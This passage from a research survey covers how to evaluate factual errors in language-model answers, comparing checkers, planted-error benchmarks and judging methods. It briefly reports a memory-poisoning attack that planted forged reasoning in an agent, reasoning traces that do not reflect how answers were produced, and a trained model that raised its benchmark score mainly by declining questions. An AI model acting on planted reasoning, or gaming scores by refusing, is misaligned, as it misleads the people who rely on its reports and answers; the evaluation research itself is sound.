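In a simulation, choosing attempts whose facts were all true raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Using this method in practice would require several attempts and a web search for every fact.

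Replacing the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length also raised its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Written reasoning may therefore not reflect how a model produced its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) documents this problem with more than 300 examples.

A model can state a false fact in its reasoning even when it can recall the correct one. For example, it might write in the middle of a calculation that a leap year has 365 days, yet answer 366 when asked directly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested how common this is in two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, using 2,500 problems. For each wrong answer, a larger model found the step responsible and classified the error as a false fact or a conflict with the context. It rewrote each false fact as a separate question, which the small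 model answered without the surrounding reasoning.

In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model got the fact right when asked about it separately. Giving a model more knowledge would not fix these errors, though asking it about each fact in isolation might expose them. The result may not hold for larger models. The study's classification has no category for invalid inferences from true premises, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers came from bad logic.

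### Reasoning ability and factual reliability

These findings raise the question of whether improving models' reasoning makes them less factual. Yu and colleagues found no study among 58 candidate sources in which one specific change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability with all else equal. In one comparison of 12 systems on two sets of factual questions, four systems trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning improved on both sets, while three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one. The systems also differed in their data and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The survey leaves the question open because a lack of suitable studies doesn't rule out a trade-off.

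The only direct evidence that models can reuse bad reasoning comes from an attack that planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory. It does not show how often reuse happens without an attacker. Correcting a bad step may not fix the final answer. In one study that the survey reviews, models sometimes accepted a valid correction to their reasoning and still gave the wrong answer.

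## What an evaluation covering every kind of error needs

No single check covers all six kinds of error, because each kind becomes visible in a different unit of text and against different evidence.

| Kind of error | Unit to check | Evidence needed | Type of method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity error | Each name, date or number in its sentence | The source or a search result | Fact-by-fact verification | A search for each item |
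| Relation error | A claim with its verb, and all claims about one person together | A passage that states the connection | Fact-by-fact verification that compares verbs | Longer claims, for which evidence is harder to find |
| Discourse link error | Two or more statements and the words that join them | The whole source, including the order of events | Reading the whole text, or comparing event orders | Processing a long source for every text |
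| Claim-strength error | A claim with its hedges, quantifiers and causal verb | The study's design and sample, and any exceptions | Comparing the strength of the claim with that of the evidence | Searches for exceptions, and expert judgment |
| Omission | Each fact the reader needs | A list of those facts | Looking for each listed fact in the text | Compiling the list and making many checks |
| Invalid step | A conclusion and its premises | The premises alone | Judging each step as if its premises were true | A judgment for every step, with false alarms that add up |

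For the Drug A answer, this comes down to five questions:

| Error | Question for the checker | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "run by Maker B" | Did Maker B carry out the study? | The source says only that it paid |
| "prevented falls" | Could this study show that the drug caused the difference? | No, it was observational |
| "all older adults" | Whom did the study cover, and did any group fare worse? | 400 people, and those with kidney disease bled more |
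| "therefore safe" | If everything before this is true, does safety follow? | No, fewer falls don't rule out other harms |
| Missing bleeding risk | Does the answer mention the bleeding? | No |

The source's sentence about kidney disease reveals two of these errors, because the exception it gives to "all older adults" is also the missing fact.

A smaller model can do some of the reading. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper, identifies generating text as the main expense in such systems. In the paper's detector, a language model reads only the short answer, while a much smaller model reads the long source without generating any text. FaStFact, a checker described in *ElementCheck* (2026), saves money by skipping searches for claims it can already judge with confidence. Skipping searches could be risky for overstated claims, which often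 sound familiar.

### Testing the checker with planted errors

To find out which errors a checker misses, an evaluator can take a sound text, plant one error of a known kind in a copy, and have the checker score both. The evaluator could make several such pairs from the sound Drug A answer in the first section by changing "funded" to "run" in one copy, stating in another that the drug prevented falls, and leaving the bleeding out of a third.

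An evaluation can test whether a checker catches invalid reasoning by joining two supported facts with a faulty "so", as in "The study followed 400 adults, so Drug A users fell less often." This is a better test than planting an unsupported conclusion such as "so the drug is safe", which a checker can reject without looking at the reasoning.

For each kind of error, the evaluator should report how often the flawed copy scores worse than the sound one, and what share of flawed copies the checker flags at the threshold it will use in practice. False alarms have to be sorted by the kind of error the checker reports, because the sound texts contain no errors. Rewording the sound texts without changing their meaning, as MontageLie does, also helps, so that a checker can't succeed by detecting which texts were edited.

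Researchers plant errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews and found 20 hallucinations. If these were spread evenly over six kinds of error, there would be about three of each, far too few to measure how well each kind is detected.

### InFi-Check

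Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, planted errors in summaries of news and Wikipedia articles. Language models wrote the summaries and linked each sentence to its evidence. Three models then voted on whether the evidence was sufficient, and the strongest of the three rewrote any sentence that failed. Finally, a model planted errors by nine methods, including these:

| Change | InFi-Check's category |
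|---|---|
| One relation replaces another from the source | Predicate |
| A forecast becomes a fact: "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew" | Predicate |
| A phrase loses its qualifier: "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue" | Entity |
| Two sentences merge, giving one subject the actions of both | Co-reference |
| Two events keep their content, but their order or their cause and effect are reversed | Discourse link |

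Stating a forecast as a fact is an error in claim strength, but InFi-Check counts it together with wrong verbs, so its results don't show how well checkers detect when uncertainty has been dropped.

The test set has 519 texts, of which 252 contain no errors. The published accuracy counts an answer as correct only when the model names the right category. GPT-4o scored 0% on discourse links with one worked example in its prompt, but this understates its detection because it flagged some of those texts under another label. The next table, calculated from the paper's full breakdown of answers, counts any flag as a detection and leaves out unreadable responses.

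| Planted error | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.2 | o3 | InFi-Checker (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 96% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Entity | 85% | 85% | 75% | 95% |
| Circumstance (such as time or place) | 100% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Co-reference | 94% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| Discourse link | 40% | 48% | 61% | 97% |
| Unsupported addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Sound texts flagged* | 8% | 5% | 12% | 10% |

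The three general models caught nearly every wrong verb but missed 39% to 60% of the discourse link errors. There were only 30 discourse link errors, so GPT-4o's true rate could be from about 25% to 58%. About 100 examples of each kind of error would narrow the margin of error to roughly 10 points either way.

Bai and colleagues trained InFi-Checker, a small model, on 15,660 texts made by the same methods, which gave it an advantage. When DeepSeek V3.2 planted the errors instead, the model's average accuracy at naming the error category fell from 91% to 81%, though it still named 80% of the discourse link errors correctly. In 13 of its 25 false alarms, it reported a co-reference error, so a developer looking for the cause could start with co-reference.

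Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors. When people checked 20 of the 252 supposedly sound texts, they found errors in two. At that rate, about 25 of the 252 would contain an error. The models in the table flagged between 12 and 30 of the 252.

### SynClaimEval

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) planted errors in single claims about long documents, such as government reports, medical papers and meeting transcripts. GPT-4o summarized each document, wrote a supported claim and altered it. A negation turns "X occurred" into "X did not occur". An entity-relation error swaps names or roles, and a discourse error reverses cause and effect or misstates what supports what.

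GPT-4o also judged claims of each kind against the documents. Averaged over four types of document and two lengths, it correctly judged 99% of the negations, 84% of the entity-relation errors, 80% of the discourse errors and 95% of the sound claims. Human annotators had confirmed the labels of 99% of the contradictory claims they checked, so wrong labels probably explain few of GPT-4o's mistakes. Discourse errors were again the hardest to judge, even though a single claim is much shorter than a whole summary.

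Neither benchmark has a separate category for widened quantifiers, omissions or invalid steps. HAD (Xu and colleagues), mentioned in the first section, does include planted omissions and faulty inferences. An automatic filter had approved its planted test items, but people accepted only about two-thirds of them as written. A person therefore needs to check each planted error before it is used as a test.

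### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that results on planted errors may not carry over to errors that models make on their own, because planted ones can contain traces of how someone made them. Bai and colleagues' results support the warning. They tested their checkers on FRANK, whose errors are real and fall into the same categories. These are the results for the version based on Qwen3 8B:

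| Measure | Planted errors | Real errors in FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or sound (balanced accuracy) | 93% | 81% |
| Predicate errors named correctly | 94% | 42% |
| Entity errors named correctly | 92% | 48% |
| Discourse link errors named correctly | 89% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on flawed texts and accuracy on sound ones. The last three rows exaggerate the drop, because a real summary can contain several errors and the checker usually reports only one. FRANK's summaries are also old, so their errors may differ from those of current models.

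SynClaimEval also shows a gap, with GPT-4o scoring an F1 of 0.97 on planted errors and 0.71 on sentences from real summaries. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because F1 depends on how much of the set is unsupported, which was 80% for the planted set and 8% for the real one. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, report average balanced accuracies of 75% to 78% for the best checkers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on a collection of human-labelled datasets with real errors. That collection has a single "hallucinated" label, so it can't show which kinds of error the checkers missed.

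Planted errors may still be enough to rank checkers correctly. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate errors in image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07, but the models tested ranked in much the same order on both. If this also holds for text, planted pairs are good for choosing between checkers and finding the kinds of error they miss, but measuring how many errors a checker will miss in use requires a human-labelled sample of real errors.

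### Letting one strong model read everything

An alternative to these separate checks is to give the whole answer to a strong model with web search and ask it to find the errors. The model is then given the inferences that connect the claims, and it can compare different parts of the text. On MontageLie's reordered stories, evaluating the whole text worked better than scoring each fact separately with the same model.

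*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on peer-review comments. Some comments misstate the paper under review, for example by complaining that it lacks a comparison it contains. In the first approach, GPT-5.5 read the whole paper and judged each comment. In the second, GPT-5.5 saw only the comment and rewrote it as up to six explicit premises, which a small, cheap model checked against the paper. Each comment received the score of its lowest-scoring premise.

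Across three fields, the premise method performed about as well as whole-text judging (AUC of 0.63 to 0.69, against 0.63 to 0.68) at about half the cost. The saving came from giving the long paper to a cheap model. When GPT-5.5 also checked the premises, the cost was about three times that of whole-text judging, and the results on language-processing papers were no better.

These AUCs are low for a frontier model, partly because some labels are doubtful. Annotators checked a sample of the premise method's misses on language-processing papers and attributed 40% of them to questionable labels. GPT-5.5 also failed on most of those comments. In that field, 4.8% of comments contained an error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that the premise method rated most suspicious, so roughly 10% to 14% of its flags were right. GPT-5.5's flags did little better than chance.

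The methods fail in different ways. Most of the premise method's false alarms in that field occurred because the rewriting added to the reviewer's words or made them vaguer. Whole-text judging did better when the labels also counted errors of judgment, such as an unreasonable request, which may not depend on any one false premise. When each method judged all the comments in a review together, GPT-5.5 had an AUC of 0.68, and averaging the two methods' rankings raised the AUC to 0.72.

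A judge should split up different things depending on the error it is meant to detect. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and a second answer to judge. Half of the answers to be judged left out part of the reference in one test, and half stated a common misconception in another.

| What the judge splits into claims | Incomplete answers: Claude Opus 4.6 | Incomplete answers: GPT-4.1 | Misconceptions: Claude Opus 4.6 | Tokens per incomplete-answer test item (Opus) |
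|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 97.5% | 570 |
| Nothing (whole-text judging) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 97.0% | 493 |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 631 |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 98.0% | 852 |

Judging the whole text was cheaper than splitting the answer into parts and better at recognizing incomplete answers. Splitting the reference worked better still, because it gives the judge a list of what the answer should contain. Asking the judge to split both in one prompt cost the most and did worse than splitting the reference alone, which is a reason to check for omissions separately.

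Omissions were easy to define in this test because the complete answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones contained half of its listed answers. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the answer worked slightly better than judging the whole text. A strict omission check is therefore useful only if the reader needs everything on the list.

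The judge could not search the web in either comparison, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger than GPT-5.5. No published test appears to compare such a model, with search, against separate checks for each kind of error. On present evidence, judging the text as a whole makes sense for discourse links and invalid steps, where splitting does the most damage, but omissions need their own list. A stronger judge might make some of the other checks unnecessary, and testing it on the planted pairs would show which ones.

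### What laboratories report as factuality

Factuality benchmarks from leading laboratories cover only some of the kinds of error in the table that opens this section. OpenAI's SimpleQA grades short answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so it measures mostly entity errors. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Belikova and Rykov list it among benchmarks that give each answer a single verdict. A false cause could make an answer fail, but the score would not distinguish it from a wrong date. SAFE, also from Google DeepMind, counts the supported facts in an answer and rewards having enough of them. None of the three gives separate figures for overstated claims, missing warnings or invalid steps.

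A model can also score higher on such a benchmark without making fewer errors. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model trained with a method called KnowRL. Its SimpleQA score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but it declined most of the questions, and the score left out refusals. On long answers, changing the source of evidence, the target number of facts or the judge affected scores more than any of the five training methods did. Removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. A laboratory that publishes a factuality score should therefore report all of these choices and the share of questions the model declined.

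### Separate figures, one total and severity weights

A high overall score can hide poor detection of particular kinds of error. GPT-4o flagged 89% of all flawed texts in InFi-Check but only 40% of those with discourse link errors. Xu and colleagues' best detector was right 89% of the time about whether a text contained a hallucination, but its F1 for faulty factual inferences was only 0.27.

Ranking models by their total number of errors can also put the worse one first. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gives 100 wrong dates and omits 5 warnings, while Model B gives 40 wrong dates and omits 30 warnings. B has fewer errors, 70 to A's 105, but A is the better model if an omitted warning is more than 2.4 times as serious as a wrong date. If wrong dates count as mild errors and omitted warnings as severe ones, NOHARM's weights of 1 and 24 give totals of 220 for A and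 760 for B.

A single score is still useful, because choosing between two products, as a hospital might, or training a model requires weighing all the errors together. Separate scores for each kind of error are also noisier, because they rest on fewer examples and annotators often disagree about labels. Merging similar categories reduces that noise, but omissions and invalid steps should stay separate because they need different checks. If developers publish the counts behind a total, users can apply their own weights.

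The weights should come from people who understand the consequences of errors in the particular use. Those people are clinicians and patients for drug advice, and editors and readers for news. A developer has an interest in giving low weights to the errors its model makes most often, and a judge model may follow a rule like the one described earlier, which treated sweeping generalizations as minor. Whoever sets the weights should set them before seeing any results.

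An evaluation should also grade the severity of each error instead of giving each kind a fixed weight. In the audit of AI scribes, invented names and sexes were critical far more often than invented dates, though all are entity errors. A fixed weight for entity errors would treat a wrong appointment date and a tenfold overdose as equally serious.
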